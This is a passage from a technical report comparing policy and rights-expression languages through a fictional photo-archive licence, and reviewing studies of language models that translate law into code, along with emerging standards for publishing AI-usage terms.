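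The first condition is harder to check than it looks, because several permissions may together cover a request that none covers alone. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) gives the example of a rule for people aged over 18 and up to 33, or over 33 and under 65. A second rule, for people over 21 and under 45, is contained in the first but fits neither age band.

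Their method splits both rules at every number that appears in either. The first rule becomes seven pieces: 18 to 21, exactly 21, 21 to 33, exactly 33, 33 to 45, exactly 45, and 45 to 65, where each range excludes its end points. The second becomes three: 21 to 33, exactly 33, and 33 to 45. All three are among the seven, so the second rule is contained in the first. The program then only has to look for identical pieces to check containment.

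The same splitting also removes prohibitions. Suppose Alice may analyse health data, but may not analyse data collected before 1 January 2010. The program splits the permission into three, for data collected before that date, on it and after it. The first piece covers the same data as the prohibition, so the program deletes both. The two remaining permissions have the same effect as the original policy. A tool that supports only permissions could then process a policy written with prohibitions.

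Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis prove that the method never changes which events a policy permits or prohibits, but it can make the policy much larger. If one rule ignores L attributes that another rule restricts, and the policies mention k values for each attribute, the first rule can split into (2k + 1)^L pieces. Five attributes with ten values each could give about four million pieces. They published a prototype but left performance tests for later, so it is not known how often real policies come near this limit.

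The same process does not work for obligations. If an obligation to pay more than 10 euros is cut at 20, it becomes three obligations: to pay between 10 and 20 euros, exactly 20, and more than 20. The user then has to make three payments instead of one. The method also does not cover duties, remedies, consequences or conditions on sets, such as "in one of these countries". Many real licences contain at least one of these.

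### The London workshop and version 3.0

W3C held a workshop on the future of ODRL in London on 20 and 21 July 2026. According to W3C's *Workshop Agenda* (2026), one session covered the open issues raised by Bonatti and colleagues, the Ghent proposals and the query-based semantics of Salas and colleagues. Another was for planning the charter of a new working group, which is the kind of group that can turn a draft into an official W3C standard.

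Iannella (2026), in *A Future Path for ODRL*, set out a plan at the workshop. Renato Iannella, who co-edited the 2018 model and co-chairs the community group, called that model "sound and robust" but in need of a semantic model to make evaluation clear. This is a milder verdict than that of Termont and colleagues, who want to change how the model handles actions, collections and constraints. The plan also includes:

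- a new identifier for the language's terms, with a process for converting existing policies
- an official register of terms, since the vocabulary keeps growing
- profiles for fields such as finance, media and data spaces
- mappings from ODRL to systems that enforce policies, including Cedar and Open Policy Agent

The last item would let an owner state terms in ODRL and have another company's gateway enforce the parts that a yes-or-no decision can cover. Iannella left open whether the result should be version 3.0 or 2.5.

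The timetable had already slipped by then. In June, according to W3C's *Meeting* (2026), the community group planned for the new working group to hold its first meeting at W3C's annual gathering in Dublin, from 26 to 30 October. Under Iannella's plan a month later, only a draft charter would be ready for Dublin, and the working group would run from January 2027 to December 2028. On that schedule, version 3.0 was still a proposal in December 2026. Meanwhile, the community group was continuing to work on its draft semantics and on new vocabularies, including one for AI uses.

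## One owner's terms written in each language

The designers of each language chose examples that suited it, so writing one licence in all six gives a fairer comparison of what the languages can express. The licence below is fictional, and the encodings are simplified and were written for this report.

A photo archive lets a customer use its images on these terms:

1. The customer's AI agent may download up to 50 images for research.
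2. The customer must delete each image within 30 days.
3. The customer must not train a model on the images.
4. The archive may revoke the licence at any time.
5. The customer cannot license the images to others.

Photo 17 shows Rosa, a passer-by who signed nothing. In this example, the law gives her a privacy claim that nobody copy the photo without her consent. Real privacy law differs between countries and has more exceptions.

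The case contains all eight of Hohfeld's relations:

| Term | The customer has | The other party has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A privilege to download | Archive: no-right that the customer refrain |
| 2 | A duty to delete | Archive: a right to the deletion |
| 3 | A duty not to train | Archive: a right that the customer not train |
| 4 | A liability to lose the licence | Archive: a power to end it |
| 5 | A disability to license others | Archive: an immunity from such licences |
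| Rosa's claim | A duty not to copy photo 17 | Rosa: a right that the customer not copy it |

### Downloading up to 50 images

```
A-Hohfeld
  IF the licence is in force AND the download is for research
  AND the customer holds fewer than 50 images,
  THEN the customer has a PRIVILEGE with respect to the archive to make it,
  BUT OTHERWISE the customer has a DUTY to the archive NOT to make it.
```

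Sergot
  P E_c D  ∧  ¬P E_c M

eFLINT
  Act download Actor customer Related to archive, image
    Holds when licence()
    Conditioned by for-research(),
      Count(Foreach copy: copy When copy.customer == customer) < 50
    Creates copy(), delete-copy(), no-training()

LegalRuleML
  <if> licence(C), forResearch(C, I), imagesHeld(C) < 50 </if>
  <then> <Permission> bearer C, auxiliary party archive:
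         download(C, I) </Permission> </then>

XACML
  <Rule Effect="Permit"> action = download, purpose = research,
                         images held < 50 </Rule>

ODRL
  "permission": { "action": "download", "target": "images",
                  "constraint": ["purpose = research", "count <= 50"] }
```

In Sergot's notation, c stands for the customer, D for "the customer has up to 50 of the images for research" and M for "the customer has more than 50". The number 50 appears only in the meanings of D and M, so a program cannot count with it.

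The A-Hohfeld version uses PRIVILEGE instead of MAY because the 1994 definition of MAY relies on the definition of FORBIDDEN, which has a misplaced "NOT". Under the definition Allen and Saxon printed, "the customer MAY download an image" means only that the customer does not have to download one.

Most of these encodings count the images the customer holds now, so a customer who deletes ten may download ten more. ODRL's `count` instead covers all downloads so far. The wording of the licence fits both readings.

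The ODRL limit has a worse problem when a rule lists several assets, because W3C tells implementers to replace that rule with one rule per asset and copy the other properties into each. A limit of 50 downloads on a rule that lists 1,000 images would therefore let the customer download each image 50 times. Grouping the images into a collection may not help, because a rule on a collection also applies to its members.

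All six encodings give the privilege to the customer because the AI agent is not a legal party. ODRL would allow the AI agent to hold it, since W3C accepts any "person or thing that takes an active role" as a party. But naming the AI agent as assignee would put the duty to delete on a program. W3C also requires whoever owes a duty to be able to perform it, and an AI agent with a download tool but no delete tool could not perform this one.

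### Deleting the images and not training on them

```
A-Hohfeld
  IF the customer downloads an image,
  THEN the customer has a DUTY to the archive to delete it within 30 days,
  AND the customer has a DUTY to the archive NOT to train a model on it.
```

Sergot
  O E_c G  ∧  O ¬E_c T

eFLINT
  Duty delete-copy Holder customer Claimant archive Related to image
    Violated when overdue()
  Duty no-training Holder customer Claimant archive Related to image
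    Violated when trained()

LegalRuleML
  <if> downloaded(C, I, Day) </if>
  <then> <Obligation> bearer C, auxiliary party archive:
         delete(C, I) by Day + 30 </Obligation>
         <Prohibition> bearer C, auxiliary party archive:
         train(C, I) </Prohibition> </then>

XACML
  <Obligation FulfillOn="Permit"> delete the file after 30 days </Obligation>
  <Rule Effect="Deny"> action = train </Rule>

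ODRL
  "obligation":  { "action": "delete", "target": "images",
                   "constraint": "date <= 2027-01-31" },
  "prohibition": { "action": "train", "target": "images" }
```

G stands for "every image is gone within 30 days of its download", and T for "a model trained on the images exists". If the customer's disk fails on day ten and destroys the images, G is true, but the customer did not bring it about and so has broken O E_c G. The weaker formula OG avoids this result but makes nobody responsible. The customer may comply with the ban on training, O ¬E_c T, even if the cloud service that runs the AI agent trains on the images. To cover that case, the archive would need O E_c ¬T, which obliges the customer to prevent training by anybody.

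In eFLINT, the download creates both duties, so they outlast the licence. If the ban on training depended on `licence()` instead, the customer would be free to train as soon as the archive revoked the licence.

ACAL, OASIS's draft redesign of XACML, requires an enforcement point to refuse access unless it can carry out every obligation. An enforcement point on the archive's server cannot delete files from the customer's computer, so if the rule is taken literally, it would have to refuse every download. Both XACML lines make sense only if the customer runs the enforcement point.

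The date in the ODRL obligation is correct only if the customer downloads everything on 1 January 2027. A profile could add a term for "days since download". If deletion were instead a duty of the download permission, with a payment of 10 euros as the consequence of failure, even customers who delete on time would have to pay. This is because the definition of Salas and colleagues requires a customer who has not fulfilled such a duty before using the permission to fulfil it afterwards and also accept the consequence, and nobody can delete an image before downloading it.

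### Revoking the licence

```
A-Hohfeld
  The archive has POWER to create the customer's DUTY to the archive
  NOT to download an image.

eFLINT
  Act revoke Actor archive Related to customer
    Holds when licence()
    Terminates licence()

LegalRuleML
  <PrescriptiveStatement key="revoked">
    <if> givesNotice(archive, C) </if>
    <then> <Prohibition> download(C, I) </Prohibition> </then>
  </PrescriptiveStatement>
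  <Override over="#revoked" under="#download"/>

XACML
  add to the Permit rule: licence status = active

ODRL
  "isReplacedBy": "policy-2"
```

There is no line in Sergot's notation here because the formula P E_a R, where a is the archive and R is "the customer has no licence", means only that the archive is permitted to end the licence. Stating that sending a notice ends the licence would require the "counts as" formula that Sergot developed with Jones.

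In eFLINT, the act shows who holds the power, but van Binsbergen and colleagues leave readers to work out the liability from the parties the act affects. The XACML version does not contain the power, so anyone who can edit the status field, including an intruder, can stop the downloads.

The languages also differ on what happens to images already on the customer's disk. In the eFLINT version, the duty to delete them continues. In ODRL, a replaced policy is void, so the deletion duty and the ban on training end along with the permission. The archive can avoid this with W3C's inheritance mechanism, by putting the lasting duties in a parent policy of both the licence and its replacement.

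### "Cannot license": breach and invalidity

Suppose the customer's AI agent agrees to license an image to a publisher. If the customer owed the archive a duty not to do so, the deal is a breach. If the customer lacked the power to license, the deal is void, meaning it has no legal effect, so the publisher gets no licence. A deal can be a breach, void, both or neither. Only acts meant to change legal relations can be void. Training a model, for example, can breach the licence but can't be void, because it still produces a model.

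"Cannot" in term 5 may mean "must not", "lacks the power to", or both. The encodings below try to express both:

```
A-Hohfeld
  The customer has DISABILITY to create another party's PRIVILEGE with
  respect to the archive to copy an image, AND
  the customer MUST NOT engage in action that would exercise such POWER.
```

Sergot
  ¬P E_c L

eFLINT
  Act sublicense Actor customer Related to archive, publisher
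    Creates may-copy() When Enabled(sublicense())

LegalRuleML
  <Prohibition> bearer C, auxiliary party archive: sublicense(C, X) </Prohibition>
  (and no rule under which a sublicence gives X a licence)

XACML
  no policy that lets the customer issue policies

ODRL
  "prohibition": { "action": "grantUse", "target": "images" }
```

If the customer signs anyway, the results are:

| Encoding | Is it a breach? | Does the publisher get a licence? |
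|---|---|---|
| A-Hohfeld | Yes | No |
| Sergot | Only if the publisher gets a licence | Not settled |
| eFLINT | Yes | No |
| eFLINT without the words from `When` onwards | Yes | Yes |
| LegalRuleML | Yes | No, because no rule creates one |
| XACML with its delegation profile | Not recorded | No, because the evaluator ignores the customer's policy |
| ODRL | Yes | Not settled |

Sergot's formula fails because E covers only successful action. If L means "the publisher has a licence", a customer with no power to license can never bring about L, so a void deal breaks no rule. Sergot cites the same objection from Makinson, whose example is a neighbour who tries and fails to prevent a fence.

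W3C defines a prohibition as an "inability" to act, which suggests that the deal is void. But it also provides remedies for when a party performs the prohibited action, which suggests that the deal is a breach.

An AI agent acting for the customer most needs to know whether the deal would be a breach, while the publisher's agent needs to know whether it would be void. If the publisher's agent relied on an encoding that covers only breach, the publisher could pay for a licence that does not exist and then infringe the archive's rights by copying the image.

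### Rosa, and rights held against everyone

If the archive owns the copyright in its photos, the customer had a duty not to copy them even before the two had any agreement, and so did everyone else. Lawyers call the archive's right a right *in rem*, in contrast to a right *in personam*, which binds a particular party such as the other side of a contract. Owning a bicycle gives the same kind of right, because strangers must leave it alone without having promised anything.

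In Hohfeld's two-party scheme, a right against everyone is a bundle of similar rights, one against each person. The archive's licence releases one customer from a few of the corresponding duties. It does not list the rest, because the customer owes them without having to agree to them.

Rosa's claim is a right of this kind, and it binds the archive as well as the customer. She also has an immunity, since a contract between those two cannot end her claim. An AI agent that reads only the licence would find permission to download photo 17 and miss the duty to her. Somebody has to encode that duty separately:

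```
A-Hohfeld
  IF p is a person other than Rosa AND Rosa has not consented,
  THEN Rosa has a RIGHT that p NOT copy photo 17.
```

Sergot
  O ¬K

eFLINT
  Duty leave-alone Holder person Claimant subject Related to image
    Holds when shows(image, subject)
    Violated when copied-without-consent()

LegalRuleML
  <if> person(X), noConsent(Rosa, X) </if>
  <then> <Prohibition> bearer X, auxiliary party Rosa:
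         copy(X, photo17) </Prohibition> </then>

XACML
  <Rule Effect="Deny"> asset = photo 17, consent = none </Rule>

ODRL (in a separate policy of type Set)
  "prohibition": { "assigner": "Rosa", "action": "reproduce", "target": "photo17" }
```

K stands for "somebody copies photo 17 without Rosa's consent". Sergot's theory allows such statements about what ought to be the case. This one applies to everyone because it doesn't identify any person, so it doesn't record who owes the duty or that they owe it to Rosa.

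The eFLINT rule covers every person in the interpreter's store of facts, including anyone a user adds later. Van Binsbergen and colleagues warn that a one-off statement about "person" applies only to the people in the store at that moment. Under either version, a person whom nobody has entered has no duty to Rosa.

LegalRuleML suits this duty well because the author can link the rule to the privacy statute and its territory. A program can then detect that the duty does not come from the licence.

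XACML and ODRL can drop Rosa's claim when they combine policies. OASIS expects that, in privacy applications, the person the information is about and the organisation that keeps it may write separate policies. Rosa's refusal would override the archive's permission under deny-overrides, but the permission would override her refusal under permit-overrides. An ODRL agreement has exactly one assigner and one assignee, so Rosa needs a policy of her own. In one of W3C's examples, one policy permits the use of an asset and another prohibits printing it. Both specify that permissions override prohibitions, so printing is allowed. If Rosa's policy gave priority to prohibitions and the archive's gave priority to permissions, the merged policy would be void, including the duty to delete.

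### Who can waive a duty

Suppose the archive emails the customer's AI agent that the customer may keep all the images for another month. The email can release the customer from the deletion duty, which the customer owes to the archive, but not from the duty concerning photo 17, which only Rosa can waive. If a rule records who is owed the duty, as in A-Hohfeld, eFLINT or LegalRuleML, the agent can work out whose consent it needs and whom to inform after a breach. A rule that said only "must not copy" would leave the agent to guess, and it would probably choose the archive, wrongly, because the archive sent the licence.

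ODRL lists two parties but, as Kebede and colleagues complained, leaves their roles unclear. W3C's own text is inconsistent about them. It defines the assignee as the party that must fulfil a duty, but in its explanation of an agreement to delete a document, the assigner must pay if nobody deletes it.

### What silence means

The licence does not mention cropping. If the AI agent wants to crop an image, the languages give it different answers:

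| Language | May the AI agent crop the image? |
|---|---|
| A-Hohfeld | Open, because IF ... THEN leaves other cases unsettled unless the drafter adds BUT OTHERWISE |
| Sergot | Open until an analyst settles it |
| eFLINT | No, if the author has declared cropping as a legal act without a rule that allows it; yes, if it is a physical action with no legal act tied to it |
| LegalRuleML | Yes in the weak sense, since no rule forbids it; no, if the program requires an explicit permission |
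| XACML | NotApplicable, which a deny-biased enforcement point turns into a refusal and a permit-biased one into access |
| ODRL | Not specified |

Kebede and colleagues point out that an ODRL permission to use data in return for payment makes sense only if using the data is otherwise forbidden. That assumption comes from the archive's right against everyone, not from the licence. An AI agent should treat an act the licence doesn't mention as forbidden if this right covers it, as with copying, and as allowed if nobody has a claim against it, as with counting the people in a photo or describing the photo in a report. A single default for the whole policy would make the agent either refuse some acts needlessly or infringe copyright, so it needs the background law as well as the licence.

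Missing facts cause a similar problem. eFLINT normally treats an unknown fact as false. This is cautious when nobody has recorded Rosa's consent, because the program treats her as not having given it. But if nobody has recorded that photo 17 shows her, the program treats the photo as not showing her and derives no duty to her.

### Coverage of the eight relations

Correlatives share a row, and the last row covers rights held against everyone.

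| Relation | A-Hohfeld | Sergot | eFLINT | LegalRuleML | XACML | ODRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and duty | Directly | By a workaround: the author must add who would be "wronged by" a failure | Directly | Directly | By a workaround: a Deny rule or an instruction to software replaces the duty, and nobody holds the right | By a workaround: a profile must define which party is owed the duty |
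| Privilege and no-right | Directly | By a workaround: a permission needs the same addition to show towards whom it holds | By a workaround: a program must check that no duty to that party forbids the act | Directly | By a workaround: Permit does not record whose claim it lifts | Directly |
| Power and liability | Directly | Not at all | Power directly; liability by a workaround, because readers must infer it from the act's effects | By a workaround: a rule gives the effect of the act, but not who holds the power | By a workaround: the delegation profile covers only the power to issue access policies | By a workaround: `grantUse` covers licensing, and a replacement policy covers revocation |
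| Disability and immunity | Directly | Not at all | By a workaround: the author must put a condition on the act's effect | By a workaround: the author omits the rule that would give the act its effect, or adds a defeater | By a workaround: under the delegation profile, the evaluator ignores policies from unauthorized issuers | By a workaround: a prohibition on `grantUse` leaves open whether a grant takes effect |
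| Right against everyone | By a workaround: "any person" is ordinary English, not a defined term | By a workaround: the formula identifies no parties | By a workaround: the rule reaches only people in the store of facts | Directly | By a workaround: a Deny rule works only where an enforcement point guards the asset | By a workaround: the holder needs a separate policy with no assignee |

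## Turning legal text into code, by hand and with language models

Even the archive's five terms could not be encoded without choosing between readings, and somebody has to make such choices for every contract or statute that a program applies. The work can go wrong at four steps:

| Step | A question about the archive's licence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reading | Does the limit of 50 count past downloads? | The code follows a reading that a court would reject |
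| Naming the facts | Is "research" one fact, or are academic and commercial research separate? | Rules use different names for the same thing and so do not connect |
| Fitting a situation to the facts | Does testing a product on the images count as research? | The program applies the right rule to the wrong facts |
| Keeping the code current | Has the archive changed its terms? | The program applies rules that have expired |

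MINT's questions help an expert choose a reading, and the FLINT frames help name the facts. Deciding whether a real situation fits those facts still takes judgement. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also note that laws and their interpretations change constantly.

A mistake in code repeats in every case. Legal errors in Australia's "robodebt" system led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people did not owe. The resulting class action settled for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023, *Encoding legislation*).

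### How far human encoders agree

Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, a language that combines defeasible rules with obligations and permissions. In the first week, the assistants worked separately on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms and then separately encoded three other provisions. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of encoders had written identically, before and after tidying up spelling, tense and syntax:

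| Average overlap between two encoders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as written | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

Agreeing on terms beforehand helped, but even after tidying, the closest pair in week 2 shared only 53% of their rules. The experiment had three participants, and the provisions changed between the weeks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

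Much of the disagreement came from differences in the level of detail. One encoder wrote a single fact for "research or study", while another wrote eight, separating courses of study from courses of research and lecturers from teachers.

The comparison also counts differences that do not affect the result, such as writing "if A or B, then C" as two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Other differences can change the result. The Act gives copyright owners a rental right over sound recordings of literary works other than computer programs. One encoder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule, while another wrote a general rule with a stronger exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues accept both as technically sound. But in this logic a condition holds only if something establishes it. If nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the general rule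 can still apply, but the rule with the extra condition cannot.

Encoders could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that only a court can settle what a provision means, and only for the provisions that a case depends on. They also cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced encoder manages four or five pages a day and risks burnout.

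Several governments, including those of Australia, Canada and France, have started projects to publish law as code. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) warns of duplicated work and inconsistent implementations.

Before language models could write code, researchers tried to speed up the reading of legal texts. In *Legal Text Interpretation*, Peters and Wyner (2016) used the General Architecture for Text Engineering toolkit to find statements of duties, in Hohfeld's sense, and the parties who bear them. Experts corrected the output, and their corrections fed into the next round. The tool was meant to support close reading. The study covered duties but not powers or immunities.

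### Language models as translators

Horner and colleagues tested eight language models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, on 22 passages about complaints from an Australian telecommunications code. The models had to write defeasible rules, which the researchers compared with an expert's encoding of 52 rules. In its best result, o3 wrote 57 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. GPT-4o, after further training on 44 other passages, wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them matched. An older system based on hand-written grammar rules had found 24 expert rules, but its developers counted 36 expert rules in total rather than 52, so the results can't be compared directly.

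In that comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but they did get conditions wrong or leave out rules. The legal text lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain clauses. One encoding included these permissions but left out the general ban on closing complaints, so a program that allows anything not forbidden could close any complaint. The models also created a fact for "complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but did not use it when they encoded that clause, so a program could not work out when the supplier had complied.

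Zhong, Huang and Du (2025), in *AgentODRL*, built a system that translates English into ODRL policies. It divides the work among several AI agents:

1. An Orchestrator judges how complicated the text is and chooses which other agents to use.
2. A Rewriter replaces references to other clauses with the content of those clauses.
3. A Splitter divides the text into separate policies when the asset, the parties or the purpose changes.
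4. A Generator writes the ODRL. It compares its draft with a checklist of parties, assets and actions from a small, specially trained model, and revises the draft until a validator finds no errors or it has tried eight times.

The team tested the system on 770 texts, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One baseline gave the model ODRL's formal vocabulary, and the other added rules for correcting mistakes. The table shows the scores out of 100 for the largest and smallest models:

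| Model and measure | Vocabulary only | With correction rules | AgentODRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, grammar | 82.1 | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1, meaning | 89.6 | 92.0 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, grammar | 79.8 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, meaning | 50.5 | 56.2 | 72.4 |

The scores in the last column appear to come from the Generator alone, with its two checks. Zhong and colleagues tested the other agents only with GPT-4.1-nano as the Generator. Those agents raised its meaning score on texts with cross-references from 62 to 81. Sending every text through the Splitter worked better on average than letting the Orchestrator choose, and used only about 4% more tokens.

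The test set is less varied than its size suggests, because the team started with 70 texts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce variants that changed the parties, assets and circumstances but kept the logic. Language models, not lawyers, scored the meaning. One listed the points in each text, and two others judged how well the policy covered them.

A policy can cover every point and still be wrong. One of the paper's examples requires drone operators to credit the Swiss mapping agency in their flight logs while using its maps. A grammar check would accept two wrong encodings of this rule. If the credit is written as a duty inside the download permission, operators would have to give it before downloading the maps. If it is written as a standalone obligation, it would also bind operators who never download them.

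### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Language models now rarely make syntax errors. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o translated 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python. Almost all of the code compiled, and the model identified most legal details accurately.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes attempts to encode four statements with a language model from January 2024. Three of the programs ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. One check returned "true" whatever the facts. Another program, about a satellite and the International Space Station, appears to have measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would treat two objects as being in the same place even if one were 400 kilometres above the other. Newer models should translate better, but users would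 still need to test for such errors.

Test cases are the most direct method. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn American tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with one function for each computed cell. Their system runs the code on completed tax returns, finds the cells with wrong values and has the model rewrite only the functions for those cells. When the system used GPT-6, the finished code got every return right in a test on accountant-prepared returns that the system had not seen.

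Passing tests does not prove that code is correct for every taxpayer. The 51 test returns ran only about 73% of the branches in the code. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's code and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to either prove each one equivalent to a reference version or find an input where the two differed. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent. Opus 5.5 had made a mistake in six of the other seven, although its code had computed about 98% of the test cells correctly.

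The seventh difference exposed a mistake in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. Comparison with an expert's version can therefore penalize a correct translation. Horner and colleagues ran into the same problem with a telecommunications code that requires a supplier to explain its procedures both to consumers who complain about delays and to those who ask for urgent treatment. The expert encoding omitted the request for urgent treatment, so the scoring marked models that included it as wrong.

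*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using a solver, like the one that analyses Cedar policies, to prove stated properties of encoded law. This needs neither test cases nor a reference version, but somebody still has to choose the right properties. For the archive, one property could be that no customer ever holds more than 50 images.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) used a solver to compare different translations of the same legal provisions. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Another step matched conditions with the same meaning, and the solver listed the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results. A language model then described some of these combinations as concrete cases for a lawyer to judge.

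Trees with similar structures still gave different answers in many cases. The models were evenly split on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators also disagree. The method automates part of the work of finding ambiguities, which Allen considered the hardest job in building MINT. It can miss an ambiguity if all the models produce the same reading. The matching may also contain errors, since Vernie and Grabmair had no reliable way to measure its accuracy.

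They also summarize *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), in which AI agents translated the GDPR into formal rules, and other AI agents and people checked them. Most failures came from choices about abstraction rather than faulty logic. The Australian encoders had differed over the same kind of choice.

### Letting the AI agent read the text

An AI agent could also read the licence or statute itself, so nobody would need to turn it into code. The agent would always have the current wording and could interpret vague words such as "research" in context. Several experiments have compared models that answer in prose with models that write rules for a separate program to apply.

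*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of American tax law. In one version, the models calculated the tax in prose. In another, they wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. In a third, experts had already encoded the law, and the model encoded only the facts of each case, with five similar cases as examples. If a program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

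| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prose | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model encodes law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | Experts encoded the law | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | Prose | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model encodes law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Experts encoded the law | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Prose | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Model encodes law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
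| GPT-5 | Experts encoded the law | 86 | 9 | 5 |

GPT-5 got more cases right when it worked in prose than when it used its own encoding of the law, but it also got more wrong. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of errors by counting overpaid tax and penalties, plus $270 for each case that a person would have to do instead. GPT-5 cost about $299 per case in prose, $123 with its own encoding and $16 with the experts' encoding. The prose estimate has a margin of $288 either way, so it is uncertain whether prose really costs more than GPT-5's own encoding. The researchers who built the cases had edited the law to remove ambiguities, so the experiment doesn't test how well a model chooses between possible readings.

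Whether prose or Prolog works better depends on the kind of question. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage, housing and immigration. It reported results for sets of only 28 to 80 hard questions, so the margins of error are wide. For baggage fees, o3 answered 38% correctly in prose, 19% with Prolog, and 91% with Prolog after seeing worked examples. For immigration appeals, which involve weighing several factors, GPT-5.1 scored 72 out of 100 in prose and at most 66 with Prolog.

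Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog programs for questions on which three OpenAI models had failed every time. Over 90% of the errors on housing law came from applying the wrong rule, while most of those on baggage fees were numerical. In the tax calculation cases, the most common error was recording the facts wrongly. Prolog does a program's calculations reliably, but it cannot check whether the model chose the right rule or facts. *Know Your Limits* (2026) likewise identifies translation into logic as the main bottleneck.

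The newest comparison, by Han and colleagues, uses complete American tax returns for 2025. The last column gives the better of two methods of repairing the code:

| Model | Prose | Prose with web search | Code, first attempt | Code, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | Not tested | 62.5% | 95% |

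The gap in scores between prose and repaired code is large even for these 2026 models, but the scores may not cover the same returns. All the prose percentages fit a set of 50 returns, and all the code percentages fit a set of 40. Tax forms also favour code because they leave little to interpret, which is why Han and colleagues chose them.

The results also show that code is hard to keep current. Opus 5.5's first attempt at the code got 92% of returns right for 2024 but only 52.5% for 2025. The older forms may have been in the model's training data.

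For the archive's licence, a program could sensibly count the images and track the 30 days, while the AI agent judges whether a use is "research". A program gives the same answer every time and leaves a record that the archive can inspect. Horner and colleagues found that language models could give different outputs for the same input, even with settings meant to prevent this.

Who does the translating also matters. If the archive publishes an ODRL version of its terms, that version is evidence of what the archive meant. If the customer's AI agent produces one from the English text, the archive has not agreed to it, and the customer could follow that code exactly and still face a claim that the translation was wrong.

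## Terms that owners publish for AI systems, and whether they are followed

Many owners already publish terms for programs to read, though most are much simpler than the photo archive's licence. The terms are mainly for crawlers, which fetch web pages in bulk to build a search index or collect training data. An AI agent that opens a page for its user can read the same terms.

### What owners can publish

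The oldest format is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed place on a website that lists the paths a named crawler may fetch. Martijn Koster introduced it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, standardised it in 2022. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

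The robots.txt file covers fetching a page but not what may be done with it afterwards (Vaughan, 2026, *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*). Some companies extend it by adding names that stand for a use. Blocking "Google-Extended" keeps a publisher's pages out of Google's Gemini chatbot, but Press Gazette notes that it has no effect on the AI summaries in Google's search results. To avoid those, a publisher would have to block Google's search crawler too.

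An IETF working group is trying to agree on standard terms for stating preferences about how AI systems use content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its draft of 19 August 2026, defines only two. `train-ai` means changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content, and `search` means helping people find the original page, which excludes generating summaries. A site that writes `train-ai=n, search=y` refuses training and allows search. A program must read `train-ai=N` as no preference, and a capital letter in `train-ai` itself makes it discard the whole line.

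Neither term has consensus yet. The IETF group removed disputed terms about AI output and was waiting for proposals on wider categories such as "inference". There is therefore no category for an AI agent that fetches an article to answer one question. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gave August 2026 as the target for both of the group's documents, but the one on attaching preferences to files had expired by late July.

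EU copyright law allows text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text or data, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to it. The sole purpose of the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is to declare whether the rightsholder has done so, by setting `tdm-reservation` to 1 if they have and 0 if not. The specification, *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, edited by Le Meur (2024), is the final report of a W3C community group, not a W3C standard. The group was still active in March 2026, when Le Meur (2026) put a proposal for a decentralised registry of opt-outs on its agenda.

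Really Simple Licensing (RSL) comes closest to a contract. Boyer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification*, include editors from Yahoo, Condé Nast and O'Reilly Media. An owner can limit a licence to certain uses, kinds of user or countries, and can demand credit, usage reports or payment. In simplified form, a licence for the archive's photos might read:

```
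<content url="/photos/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage"> ai-input </permits>
    <payment type="crawl"> 0.015 US dollars </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

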